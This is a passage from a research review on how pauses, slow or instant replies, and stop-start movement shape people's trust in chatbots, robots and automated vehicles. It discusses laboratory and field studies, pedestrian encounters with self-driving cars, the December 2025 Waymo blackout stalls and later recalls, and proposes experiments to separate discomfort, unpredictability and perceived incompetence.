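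In one version of the drive, the car braked late at the sixth and tenth intersections. Average trust started at about 77 and rose over the first five intersections. It fell sharply at the sixth, rose over the next three, and fell again at the tenth. The first late stop had a much larger effect than the second, and trust grew more slowly after the first late stop than at the beginning.

Even careful observers would show this pattern, which can look like an overreaction. Suppose someone starts as if they had already seen three smooth stops and one late one, and estimates the chance of a smooth stop from the running count. Their estimate begins at 75% and reaches 89% after five smooth stops. A late stop lowers it to 80%, three more smooth stops raise it to 85%, and a second late stop lowers it to 79%. The first late stop lowers the estimate by nine percentage points and the second by six. The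 first three smooth stops raise it by 11 points, but the three after the first late stop raise it by only five. To show that people overreact, researchers would have to compare their ratings with an estimate like this one.

Trust also varied a lot between people. Liu and colleagues classified 138 participants as "confident" or "skeptical." Confident people started with more trust, lost it more slowly when the car braked late, and had more trust during recovery. If both groups used the rating scale in the same way, their trust can't have matched the car's reliability equally well.

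Some models use outcomes like these to estimate trust as a task goes on. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe OPTIMo, which infers a person's trust in a robot from the robot's task performance, its failures and how often the person intervenes. If a robot paused and then succeeded without help, such a model might count only the success, even if the pause had worried the person watching.

Liu and colleagues counted the car's late stops as failures of reliability, but these stops were also visible changes in behavior. The ratings therefore can't show whether viewers thought the car had nearly missed the stop line or just disliked how hard it braked.

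## Pauses and slow answers

Researchers can study the effect of a pause by itself, because they can change how long an answer takes without changing the answer. A sales forecast of 40 boxes is the same forecast whether it takes one second or 12, so if people trust the slow one less, they are reacting to the delay. When a car brakes late, by contrast, the delay itself may make the car more dangerous.

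### Slow predictions from colleagues and algorithms

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first two, participants imagined they worked in university admissions or sales and had to consult either a colleague or a statistical algorithm before making a prediction. The researchers described half the predictions as quick ("immediately") and half as slow ("after a long pause"). Participants thought slow predictions were more accurate than quick ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from the algorithm.

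The third study repeated the sales task with 486 people, who rated accuracy from 1 to 7:

| Source of the prediction | Rated accuracy when quick | Rated accuracy when slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness helped the colleague about seven times as much as it hurt the algorithm. Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived effort and difficulty. Participants thought slow predictions had taken more effort, whether a colleague or the algorithm made them. But 81% said predicting sales was difficult for a person, while 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants expected a colleague's prediction to be more accurate when they thought it had taken more effort, but perceived effort was unrelated to the algorithm's rated accuracy. This explains why slowness didn't help the algorithm, but not why it hurt. Efendić and colleagues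 suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

Two versions of a fourth study, with 100 people each, tested the effect of difficulty. Participants read that a prediction was very difficult, because only one or two useful pieces of information were available, or easy, because there were nine or ten. When it was difficult, they rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one version and no differently in the other. The overall effect of speed on ratings of the algorithm was not significant in either version. In a supplementary study, people preferred slow predictions from an algorithm of average expertise, so people do not always distrust slow algorithms.

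Participants in these studies read about the delays rather than waiting through them, so irritation at waiting can't explain the results. In the fifth study, 236 people rated an algorithm's real forecasts for 12 upcoming English football matches. One group read that the algorithm had produced every forecast quickly, and the other that it had produced every forecast slowly. The slow group's ratings were 0.44 points lower on the first forecast and 0.78 points lower on the last. The matches hadn't taken place yet, so participants learned nothing about the algorithm's accuracy between the first forecast and the last.

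In the last study, 200 people picked three forecasts from a list of 12, with a bonus of five pence for each correct pick. The list showed a response time for each forecast, either 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. People picked quick forecasts 63.5% of the time. The response times were assigned at random, so choosing by speed could not improve their odds, and it could lower them if it led someone to pass over a stronger forecast. Americans, who knew less about the league than British participants, picked quick forecasts more often (67.6% against 59.3%). People who know little about a subject may rely more on speed because they have less other information to judge by.

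### Robots that pause or say "um"

In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2023) let people either name the emotion on a photographed face themselves or wait for a partner to do it. Before each of 40 questions, the partner announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant decided who would answer. In an online version with 100 people, the partner was supposedly an AI, a robot or a human. The longer the announced wait, the less people trusted the partner and the less often they let it answer.

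A computer simulated the partner and picked the waits at random. Participants never saw any of the partner's answers, so they had no evidence that slow answers were worse. The drop in reliance is also hard to interpret because letting the partner answer could take 20 seconds, so someone in a hurry might refuse even if they thought the partner was excellent. The trust ratings suggest that impatience was not the only cause, although answers to a single question about trust may also reflect annoyance.

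The wait had a weaker effect on trust with a physical robot. Online, the wait and the type of partner together accounted for 56% of the variation in average trust ratings. When 17 students sat in front of a small talking robot, the wait accounted for only 7%.

In speech, a pause can also signal refusal, because people often hesitate before they say no. Someone who answers an invitation with "um, I'll let you know" probably isn't coming. *To 'errr' is robot* (Chen and Yao, 2025), a study from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, tested whether listeners interpret a robot's hesitation the same way. In the study, 63 people watched videos of a humanoid robot responding to a person's requests and questions, sometimes fluently and sometimes with hesitations. In a later memory test, they were more likely to remember the hesitant responses as refusals. Another 59 people heard the same conversations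 as exchanges between two humans and showed a bias of about the same size.

A robot might say "um" because its software needs time or because a designer wrote it into the script. A listener who takes the "um" for a refusal could stop relying on a robot that has agreed to help. This underreliance would not involve any loss of trust in the robot's ability, so a questionnaire about reliability would not detect it.

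### Chatbots that answer too quickly

A chatbot's replies can seem less thoughtful and less useful when they begin very quickly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 American adults three tasks to complete with a chatbot's help, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. Each group waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply to begin, and the text then appeared at the same pace for everyone. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the replies as less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did (6.19 against 6.44).

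GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and the researchers assigned the waits at random, so there is no reason to think the slower groups got better answers. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 45% said it made little or no difference. A few in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had failed. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the chatbot's information, how many prompts they wrote, or how often they copied the chatbot's text.

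*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a much larger effect outside the laboratory. It used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and can vote for the better answer. Most answers stream, so the text appears as the model writes it. When a model had already answered the same prompt, the site decided at random whether to reuse a stored answer. A stored answer typically took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, while a new one took 4.3 seconds.

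Visitors had judged 265 of these texts both streamed and shown all at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes (those that weren't ties) when it streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. The two figures don't add up to 100% because each text competed against answers from other models. When the text appeared all at once, visitors were 12 percentage points more likely to call it superficial and seven points more likely to call it incorrect. Stored answers can go out of date, but leaving out time-sensitive questions hardly changed the penalty for appearing all at once.

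An answer that appeared at once was penalized partly because of the contrast with an answer still streaming next to it. When both answers streamed, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. For an answer that appeared at once, the rate was 3.0 percentage points lower if the other answer streamed, and 1.4 points lower if the other also appeared at once.

Slower streaming had no detectable effect on an answer's chance of winning. Chen and colleagues looked at 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed, and used busy periods at the model providers to estimate the effect of delay. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by somewhere between a loss of 5.4 points and a gain of 1.4. It also made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. In records of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, people were also less likely to continue after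 a slow reply.

Fewer follow-up questions might mean less checking. The participant who caught ChatGPT's conflicting Tesla dates might have given up sooner if each follow-up question had taken a minute. Slow answers could therefore increase overreliance even if they don't increase trust. However, Chen and colleagues had no data on how many of the questions people didn't ask would have checked an answer.

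### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from asking people different questions. Efendić and colleagues asked about accuracy, while the clearest effect Tan and colleagues found was on thoughtfulness. People thought the slow sales algorithm had worked harder, but not that it was more accurate. Similarly, people thought the slower chatbot was more thoughtful, but did not trust its information significantly more.

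This doesn't explain why the chatbot seemed more useful after 9 seconds, or why instant answers lost so many votes. Perceived difficulty might explain the first result, since a short wait may seem appropriate if people think that advising a friend about a career is hard for a chatbot. But Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard the tasks seemed, and they found no sign that the effect of delay differed between creative tasks and advice. Perceived difficulty fits the French votes less well, because many of the repeated prompts were simple questions, such as the capital of France, for which an instant answer should seem normal. For short answers alone, the estimated penalty was 19 points, but the margin of error was about 20 points either way, so this is weak evidence against the difficulty explanation.

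Another possibility is that people give credit for work they can see. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Buell and Norton (2011) with simulated travel and dating websites. Users valued a site more when it displayed its search in progress, but watching the display for longer didn't make them value it more. The French results show the same pattern if streaming text counts as visible work. But visible work can't explain the results of Tan and colleagues, whose participants saw only a pulsing cursor during the extra seconds.

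Streaming text may also just be easier to read than a block that appears all at once. Zhou (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, tested five display speeds with 297 people and found that speed was related to how trustworthy an AI writing tool and how good its text seemed. According to Chen and colleagues, the effect on perceived quality was small, and the best-rated pace was slightly faster than average reading speed. They propose an experiment in which some readers learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. This should reduce the advantage of streaming if people reward visible effort, but make no difference if streaming is just easier to read.

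People's expectations of the machine probably matter too. In free-flowing conversation, they may expect a quick response. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made virtual characters seem less competent and left people less willing to talk to them again. Replies can also seem too fast. Chen and colleagues mention a field experiment in which a chatbot misunderstood customers and human agents then took over. When the agents replied unusually quickly with AI help, the customers took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to the chatbot. Because expectations can explain almost any result afterwards, a proper test would measure them before people see the delay, as Efendić and colleagues sometimes did with perceived difficulty.

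Under all of these explanations, people's judgments changed for reasons unrelated to quality. The football forecasts, the stored answers and the answers given after random waits had the same content, or the same expected quality, at every speed. Such delays can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Maehigashi and Yamada suggest using longer waits to reduce excessive trust, which could bring average trust closer to the right level. But unless the longer waits come mainly before wrong answers, people will also trust the right answers less.

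### Time to think

A delay can also give people time to form their own opinion. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied how quickly an algorithm gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Their reliance became more sensitive to the algorithm's quality, which is an improvement in what Lee and See call resolution.

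Tan and colleagues cite this result as evidence that people take delay as a sign of deliberation. But if slowness only made algorithms seem more careful, people should also have followed the bad ones more. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their way of estimating with the algorithm's. Park's (2020) thesis on the same experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, presents slower interaction as a chance for deliberate thinking.

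*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which varied how long people had to decide, supports this explanation. When an AI gave a wrong prediction, people with 10 seconds disagreed with it 48% of the time, and people with 25 seconds disagreed 67% of the time. Those trials included only wrong predictions, so they can't show whether the extra time also made people reject good advice.

Waiting can help in this way only if people have something to think about. Maehigashi and Yamada's participants never saw the photograph when they let the partner answer, so they couldn't use the wait to judge the face themselves. Efendić and colleagues' participants only read about delays. In the chatbot experiment, only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay said they had used it to do something like reread the instructions or plan their next question.

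### When slow answers are more often wrong

Delays in real chatbots aren't always random. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more time. *U-Space* (2026) compared the reasoning behind right and wrong answers on four benchmarks. The median reasoning for wrong answers was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as for right answers, although the lengths overlapped a lot.

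*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared different attempts at the same question by ten models and found that longer attempts were less likely to be right. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions might produce both long reasoning and mistakes. The result suggests that when a model takes unusually long on a question, the delay may be a sign of difficulty rather than care.

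Whether a long answer is more likely to be wrong depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of math problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time in its best groups, where the answers were fairly short, but only 44% of the time in the group with the longest answers. The accuracy of QwQ and Qwen3 stayed about the same regardless of length.

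How well length predicts correctness also depends on the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how often length alone could identify the right answer in a pair of one right and one wrong. On the same set of math problems, it did so for 84% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the success rate fell by 8 to 22 percentage points. Someone who learned to distrust one chatbot's long pauses on math problems could be misled by another chatbot or in another subject.

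Experience with people may not be a good guide to interpreting a model's slow answers either. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), models tended to reason longer about puzzles that also took people longer. But the relationship between an attempt's length and its success was opposite for models and people.

Users see only the total wait, so they can't tell whether an answer was slow because of long reasoning or a busy server. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. It reasons for a long time on 100 of them and gets 50 right, and it reasons briefly on the other 900 and gets 810 right. If only the long reasoning causes delays, slow answers are right 50% of the time, and a person who is right 75% of the time should decide those cases alone. Suppose instead that a busy server also delays 200 of the 900 brief answers at random. Of the 300 slow answers, 230 (77%) are then right.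 Slow answers are still less reliable than quick ones, but the person would now do slightly better to accept them.

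## Stop-start movement in vehicles and robots

A chatbot's pause only makes its user wait, but when a car brakes and moves off again, its passengers feel the change in speed and people nearby have to work out whether it is safe to go in front of it. Passengers mostly want to know whether the car can handle the situation, while a pedestrian at the curb wants to know whether the car will still be stopped in five seconds.

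### Passengers at blind junctions

In the warehouse study, Oliveira and colleagues programmed the pods that didn't creep out at junctions to seem as if they were in contact with each other. These pods stopped to let an approaching pod pass even before the passenger could see it.

Those stops were justified because the other pod was coming, but passengers didn't always see them that way. One correctly guessed that the pod had stopped because something was coming. Another was puzzled that it had stopped for a vehicle it couldn't have detected. A third would probably have gone, because the other pod had seemed farther away. A correct stop can look like a mistake if passengers can't see the reason for it, or if the vehicle leaves a bigger margin than a human driver would.

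After the researchers explained the two driving styles, one passenger pointed out that pedestrians and cyclists don't communicate with pods, so slowing down to look might be safer than driving straight through. Passengers in both groups also complained about sharp turns, which were more noticeable in the pods that didn't slow. The rougher ride in those pods could have hidden some of the effect of hesitation on trust.

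Averaged over the four rides, trust was 3.8 points lower in the creeping pods, on a scale from 12 to 84. Calculations from the published statistics show that the data are compatible with any effect from a drop of almost 10 points to a rise of about two. The gap was widest after the second ride, at 6.8 points, because trust in the creeping pods had hardly changed since the first ride while trust in the others had risen by three. That gap would be statistically significant if tested alone, but it is the largest of four and may be due to chance. By the last ride, it had narrowed to 2.2 points. If the pattern is real, hesitation delayed the growth of trust more than it lowered its final level.

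All the passengers worked for a car manufacturer, mostly in administrative jobs, and they rode slowly inside a building with only one other vehicle. People who experience the same creeping movement in city traffic might react quite differently.

### Gentle braking and full stops

Smoother driving isn't always more trustworthy. In *Trust in what?* (2021), Ekman, Johansson and colleagues had 18 people ride around a Swedish test track in a Volvo that the passengers believed was driving itself. A test driver, whom the researchers introduced as a technician, was actually operating it from the back seat.

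Each participant experienced two driving styles. In the "defensive" style, the car accelerated gently, braked at only 0.10 to 0.13 g (1 g is about 9.8 meters per second squared), kept well away from other road users, and kept rolling where it could. In the "aggressive" style, it accelerated harder, braked at 0.17 to 0.32 g, passed closer to others, and came to a complete stop. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 immediately after each of seven situations.

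| Situation | Median trust, defensive | Median trust, aggressive | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a red light | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Overtaking a moving car | 5 | 5 | No |
| Roundabout | 6 | 6 | No |
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 6 | 5 | No |
| Stopping at a barrier | 6.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Passing a cyclist | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Meeting an oncoming car | 6 | 6 | No |

Besides being more comfortable, the defensive car gave passengers much earlier warning that it would stop at the red light. Stopping from 80 km/h takes roughly 190 to 250 meters at the defensive car's usual braking rates, compared with 80 to 150 meters at the aggressive car's. Passengers in the defensive car could see the light in the distance and feel the car slowing for it. They liked the gentle braking, but they may have trusted the car more because of the early warning.

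At the pedestrian crossing, the median rating on the spot was higher for the defensive car, which slowed and kept rolling, but in their comments participants found the aggressive car more trustworthy, mainly because it came to a full stop. One said that their trust rose because the car had clearly stopped to let the person walk. A full stop is less smooth for the passenger, but it leaves less doubt about who is going first. The stop may not account for the whole difference, because the defensive car also drifted slightly over the center line after the pedestrian crossed, and some participants remembered that as a traffic violation.

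Participants compared the aggressive car to a novice driver, although the same experienced driver drove in both styles. Their lower trust may have been justified, because a car that brakes late and passes close to a cyclist has less room to correct a mistake. Driving style had little effect at the barrier and when meeting an oncoming car, and Ekman and colleagues thought this was because the task seemed easy. They warned that passengers learn little about a car's limits in easy situations and may come to trust it too much. A car that never shows visible difficulty could cause the same problem if its roads are too easy to reveal its weaknesses.

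The study can't isolate the effect of stop-start movement because it had only 18 participants and the two styles differed in so many ways. The order in which people experienced the styles also affected their ratings in three of the seven situations.

### A shuttle that felt jerky

Comfort and trust tend to go together, but this doesn't show that a jerky ride causes low trust. *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, by Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold, describes a study in which 55 people rode in a four-seat driverless shuttle on a disused English airfield. After the rides, people who rated the shuttle as more comfortable also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.62. Comfort ratings could account for about 39% of the variation in trust between people. But the correlation could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything, or because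 passengers who trust a vehicle relax and feel more comfortable in it.

The experimental part of the study distinguishes comfort from trust more clearly. Each passenger rode at a top speed of 8 or 16 km/h, facing forward or backward, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. At the lower speed, average trust was 8.7 facing forward and 8.6 facing backward. At the higher speed, it was 8.3 facing forward but only 6.7 facing backward. Comfort ratings did not differ significantly between these conditions.

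Some passengers described the shuttle as "jerky" or "abrupt" when it changed direction, especially at the lower speed, yet they trusted it more at that speed. Motion sickness doesn't explain the results either. Nausea ratings were very low throughout, and the highest came from slow rides facing backward, where trust was still 8.6.

Paddeu and colleagues suggest that people facing backward trusted the shuttle less because they couldn't see where it was going. That fits the small effect of seat direction at 8 km/h, when an unexpected movement would matter less, and the much larger effect at 16 km/h. If they are right, a sudden stop would probably reduce trust more among passengers who aren't watching the road, such as those reading or working.

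The researchers varied speed and seat direction but not the shuttle's jerkiness, so the comments about jerky movement are only weak evidence of its effect. The comfort score could also have masked discomfort from jolts, because it averaged six ratings, including noise and temperature, and the shuttle had a loud warning sound and no air conditioning in July.

However, many passengers said they preferred the faster ride, even though they trusted it less. Some called the slow one boring. A vehicle that always drives slowly to avoid alarming its passengers might earn high trust ratings and still lose them to other forms of transport.

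### What a stopped car tells other people

People outside the car see the same stop but don't feel it. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied the encounter from the side of those outside in *The Halting Problem* (2023), using YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed in self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the encounters and gives the size of the collection as 18 hours of footage from 70 videos.

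A family of four stood at the curb of a residential street with no crossing. As a self-driving car approached and slowed, the two adults waved it on, but it stopped next to them for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving, and they jumped back onto the sidewalk. The person in the back seat rolled down the window and apologized for the car.

If a human had been driving, each of these moves would have been a reply to the one before. A driver who sees the wave and still stops is declining the offer and offering to let the pedestrians go first. Waiting confirms that offer, and after 11 seconds most people would feel sure of it. The family mistakenly treated the car's stop as part of this kind of exchange. According to the Copenhagen account, the car stopped to avoid hitting them and did not understand their signals, so it could start again whether or not they had crossed.

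A stationary car may be yielding or stuck, and the two look alike from the curb. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem. The difference matters because people should go ahead of a car that is yielding but keep clear of one that is stuck and could start again at any moment.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 human drivers who stop beside a waiting pedestrian stay there until the pedestrian has crossed, while a self-driving car does so 70 times in 100. A pedestrian who treats them the same way will have the self-driving car start toward them 30 times in 100, compared with five for human drivers. The car's hesitation causes overreliance here because the pedestrian takes the stop as a sign that the car will wait. Most of the worry about hesitant machines is instead that people will trust them too little.

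Stops like these also happen in ordinary traffic. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) reports that filmed cars most often responded to unusual situations by halting. The videos also show a halt at a four-way stop where another driver was slow to enter the junction, and one where someone had left a traffic cone slightly out of place. A halt is therefore some evidence that the software can't interpret something, but poor evidence that the road is dangerous.

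Human drivers sort out such misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance. Brown and colleagues suggested that automated cars could communicate more through movement by combining gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. A car could use these to make an offer to another road user, accept one, or show that it is in a hurry. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that showing one's intentions by driving slowly or quickly is a fundamental skill that computers still struggle with.

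The videos are good evidence of how a stop misleads people, because they show who moves and when. They can't show how often any of this happens, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, an awkward stand-off makes a better video than an uneventful drive, and the cars date from 2023 or earlier.

The same problem occurs indoors. In the airport encounter described in *Walking with Robots*, a cleaning robot created a conflict by halting in front of two groups of passengers. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived. In another of the videos, a robot headed for a gap between people lining up at a café. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled from side to side. One of them widened the gap further. The robot then turned and drove around the far side of the line, where another person had to step out of its way.

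The people in that line were as polite to the robot as they would be to another pedestrian, but it didn't help. The airport's cleaning staff, who saw the robots daily, had adapted better. They took over by hand when a robot got too close to people, and preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. This is close to appropriate reliance, since they relied on the robots to clean empty floors but not to get through a crowd. A traveler who meets a robot only once has no chance to learn when to rely on it.

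*But where are you going* brings together five studies at a large warehouse where workers share the building with robots every day. The workers were most concerned with how the robots moved, including how consistently they moved, how much distance they kept, and whether they indicated that they had sensed a person.

### Hesitation as a deliberate signal

If a plain stop is ambiguous, a robot might do better to hesitate in a way that people recognize. When two people reach for the same object, one of them often stops partway, and the other understands and takes the object. In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) recorded such movements and extracted their typical pattern of acceleration. A robot arm that followed this pattern when someone got in its way avoided the collision as an ordinary safety stop would, but also looked hesitant.

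People recognized the robot's movement as hesitation, both in online surveys and when working beside it. But in a shared task, the movement didn't significantly improve or harm the pair's performance or people's opinion of the robot, compared with the abrupt stops typical of industrial robots.

A later version, tested in Moon's 2017 thesis *Negotiating with robots*, did better. It used a program called the Negotiative Hesitation Generator to create the robot's movements in real time as the person moved. By design, the person and the robot often needed the same thing at once. Pairs using the new gestures settled these conflicts faster and did significantly better on the task, with no loss of safety. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) also compared the gestures with a robot that only stopped, and reported positive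 results.

The difference between the two versions may come from what the person can do with the signal. A person who recognizes that a robot is hesitating still doesn't know whether it will go next. If the robot then withdraws when the person keeps reaching, or resumes when the person holds back, the hesitation leads to a decision. The pause that the family at the curb saw didn't respond to them and ended at the wrong moment. This explanation is only plausible, because the experiments also differed in other ways and no single experiment has compared a plain stop, a fixed gesture and one that responds to the person.

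Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) describe a wheeled robot that backs away at a bottleneck to show that the person should go first. In one version it reversed 19 centimeters in one second, and in another it reversed 54 centimeters in three seconds. A stopped robot could be yielding, stuck or about to go. Reversing suggests that it isn't about to go, which is the most dangerous possibility to miss. Reversing would work less well on a road, where a car backing up may surprise whoever is behind it.

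These gestures indicate a conflict over who moves first, but reveal little about whether the robot is likely to make an error. Hough and Schlangen tried to convey the robot's uncertainty, which is more closely related to error. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) summarizes their work with a simple robot that expressed different degrees of uncertainty through how it carried out its actions. Observers judged its uncertainty more reliably when the designers had built this into its movement. Such hesitation would be diagnostic if the robot's uncertainty matched its error rate. If the robot were confidently wrong, it would move smoothly toward the wrong object, and observers who had learned to interpret its movements would be less likely to stop it.

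### Robotaxis that stop in traffic

An automated car that can't safely continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, and the simplest way is to stop. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects incidents in which stopping caused problems. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, blocking buses, light rail and streetcars. At a hearing in 2024, people complained that driverless cars stopped suddenly and caused accidents. In another incident, cars stopped because of bad weather, as designed, but obstructed other vehicles.

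Most of the paper's suggested remedies concern where and how a car stops. For example, a car could first find a spot outside the traffic lanes, or slow down less abruptly. This would help the people behind it even if its software were just as uncertain. However, a list of incidents can't show how often cars stop needlessly, because nobody reports the trips without needless stops.

A power cut in December 2025, which Waymo said affected nearly a third of San Francisco, stalled many of its cars at once. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars freezing mid-ride and social media videos of several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. One passenger waited several minutes, phoned customer support, then got out and walked. In The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up When a Blackout Took Down San Francisco's Traffic*,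 the passenger says many people were crossing because the traffic lights were out, and he believed the car "just didn't know what to do."

A car's request for a confirmation check suggests some doubt about the junction, but the length of the stop also depends on the backlog of requests. Suppose a team can answer 600 requests an hour. At 500 an hour, cars wait only briefly. At 900, the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and a car that sends its request after one hour waits 30 minutes. The junction is no harder than before, but to the passenger, the car has seemed unable to handle it for half an hour.

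Some cars may have stopped because other cars blocked them, rather than because their software was uncertain. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first. A passenger in the third car of such a line would have learned nothing from the stop about the car's ability to cross a dark junction.

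Waymo's account gives the number of dark traffic signals its cars crossed, but not the number of cars that stalled. Without the second number, nobody can tell whether the passenger's loss of trust was out of proportion. The stalls were also far easier to notice than normal crossings, because a car blocking an avenue holds up hundreds of people. People who judged the service by what they saw in person or online that weekend would probably have underestimated how often it worked.

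Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked during smaller outages. It said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively". A car with information that the whole district has lost power can interpret a dark signal more easily, so it has less reason to hesitate. This change reduces the car's uncertainty as well as its visible hesitation. Waymo gave no figure for how often the checks had corrected a wrong decision, so it is unclear whether crossings also became safer.

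Nearly a year later, regulators were concerned with the opposite fault. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school bus rules. Later that month, the company issued two recalls. One was for cars that had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and gives the fleet size as 4,488. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) cites a report with a lower count, 3,871, and says that an update for the hand-signal problem was already in place.

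A car that stops for a police officer and then drives on too early resembles the one that stopped for the family. The first stop would give an onlooker reason to trust the car, because it seems to have understood the signal. None of these reports connects the faults to the more decisive driving that Waymo promised after the power cut. But they show why counting needless stops is a poor way to judge such a change, since a car can lower that count by stopping less often or for less time, even when it should stay stopped.

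### Discomfort, perceived incompetence and unpredictability

A needless stop could lower a passenger's trust because it is physically unpleasant, makes the car look incompetent, or leaves the passenger unsure what will happen next. The remedy depends on which of these matters most. Softer braking would reduce the discomfort, and passengers who don't know what to expect would need earlier warning. If passengers think the car is incompetent, they may be right, in which case the designers need to fix the driving.

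Physical discomfort can't fully explain these changes in trust. The viewers in the study by Liu and colleagues felt no braking, yet their trust fell sharply when the car stopped late. In the shuttle, trust changed with speed and seat direction while comfort barely did. Neither result rules out an effect of discomfort on real roads, where the braking is harder. Ekman and colleagues' passengers did complain about it, but their aggressive car also braked later and drove closer to other people, which could have made it seem less competent and less predictable.

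To isolate discomfort, researchers would have to change how a stop feels and nothing else. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a better variable for this than braking force, because a car that brakes more gently has to start earlier and so gives more warning. Passengers feel high jerk as a jolt. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 3 meters per second squared has a jerk of 10 meters per second cubed, while one that takes 1.5 seconds has a jerk of 2. Both cars can begin braking at the same moment and reach the same maximum deceleration, although the second needs slightly more distance to stop.

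To test the effect of unpredictability separately, researchers could have the car sound a neutral tone two seconds before some stops, without giving a reason. The tone would help passengers anticipate a stop but not judge whether it was justified. It would also let them brace themselves, so the researchers should include gentle stops, for which bracing hardly matters.

To test whether passengers trust a car less because its stops make it seem incompetent, researchers could explain a stop afterward, for example by showing a recording of a cyclist who had been hidden behind a van. If passengers could see the cyclist beforehand, the stop would seem more sensible but also be easier to predict, so either could explain a change in trust. Explaining the stop afterward can't change how comfortable or predictable it was. If trust still recovers, passengers must have trusted the car less because it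 seemed to stop without a good reason.

| Change to the stop | If discomfort lowers trust | If unpredictability lowers trust | If perceived incompetence lowers trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower jerk | Trust improves | Little change | Little change |
| Neutral tone two seconds before | Little change for gentle stops | Trust improves | Little change |
| Good reason shown afterward | Little change | Little change | Trust recovers |

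Combining the three changes gives eight kinds of stop, and each passenger could experience all of them. The order would have to be random, because the first late stop in the study by Liu and colleagues had a much larger effect than the second. The passengers would also need to sit in a real car or a moving simulator, because a video can test only the last two rows of the table.

Questionnaires alone are a weaker way to separate the causes. Researchers could ask passengers how uncomfortable, unpredictable and incompetent a car seemed, and check which rating best predicts trust. But passengers who dislike the ride may rate the car badly on all three. Similarly, comfort and trust may have been correlated in the shuttle study because some people rate everything highly.

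The task is simpler with pedestrians in one respect, because a car's braking causes them no physical discomfort. Researchers could pause a video or virtual scene while the car is stationary, ask people whether it will go first, and compare their answers with what it does. A car that stops for exactly ten seconds at every junction might look incompetent but be easy to predict. A very capable car that yields to some people and not to others, for reasons they can't see, would look competent but be hard to predict. If people step out at the right moments in front of the first car and at the wrong ones in front of the second, predictability matters more to their safety than how competent the car seems.

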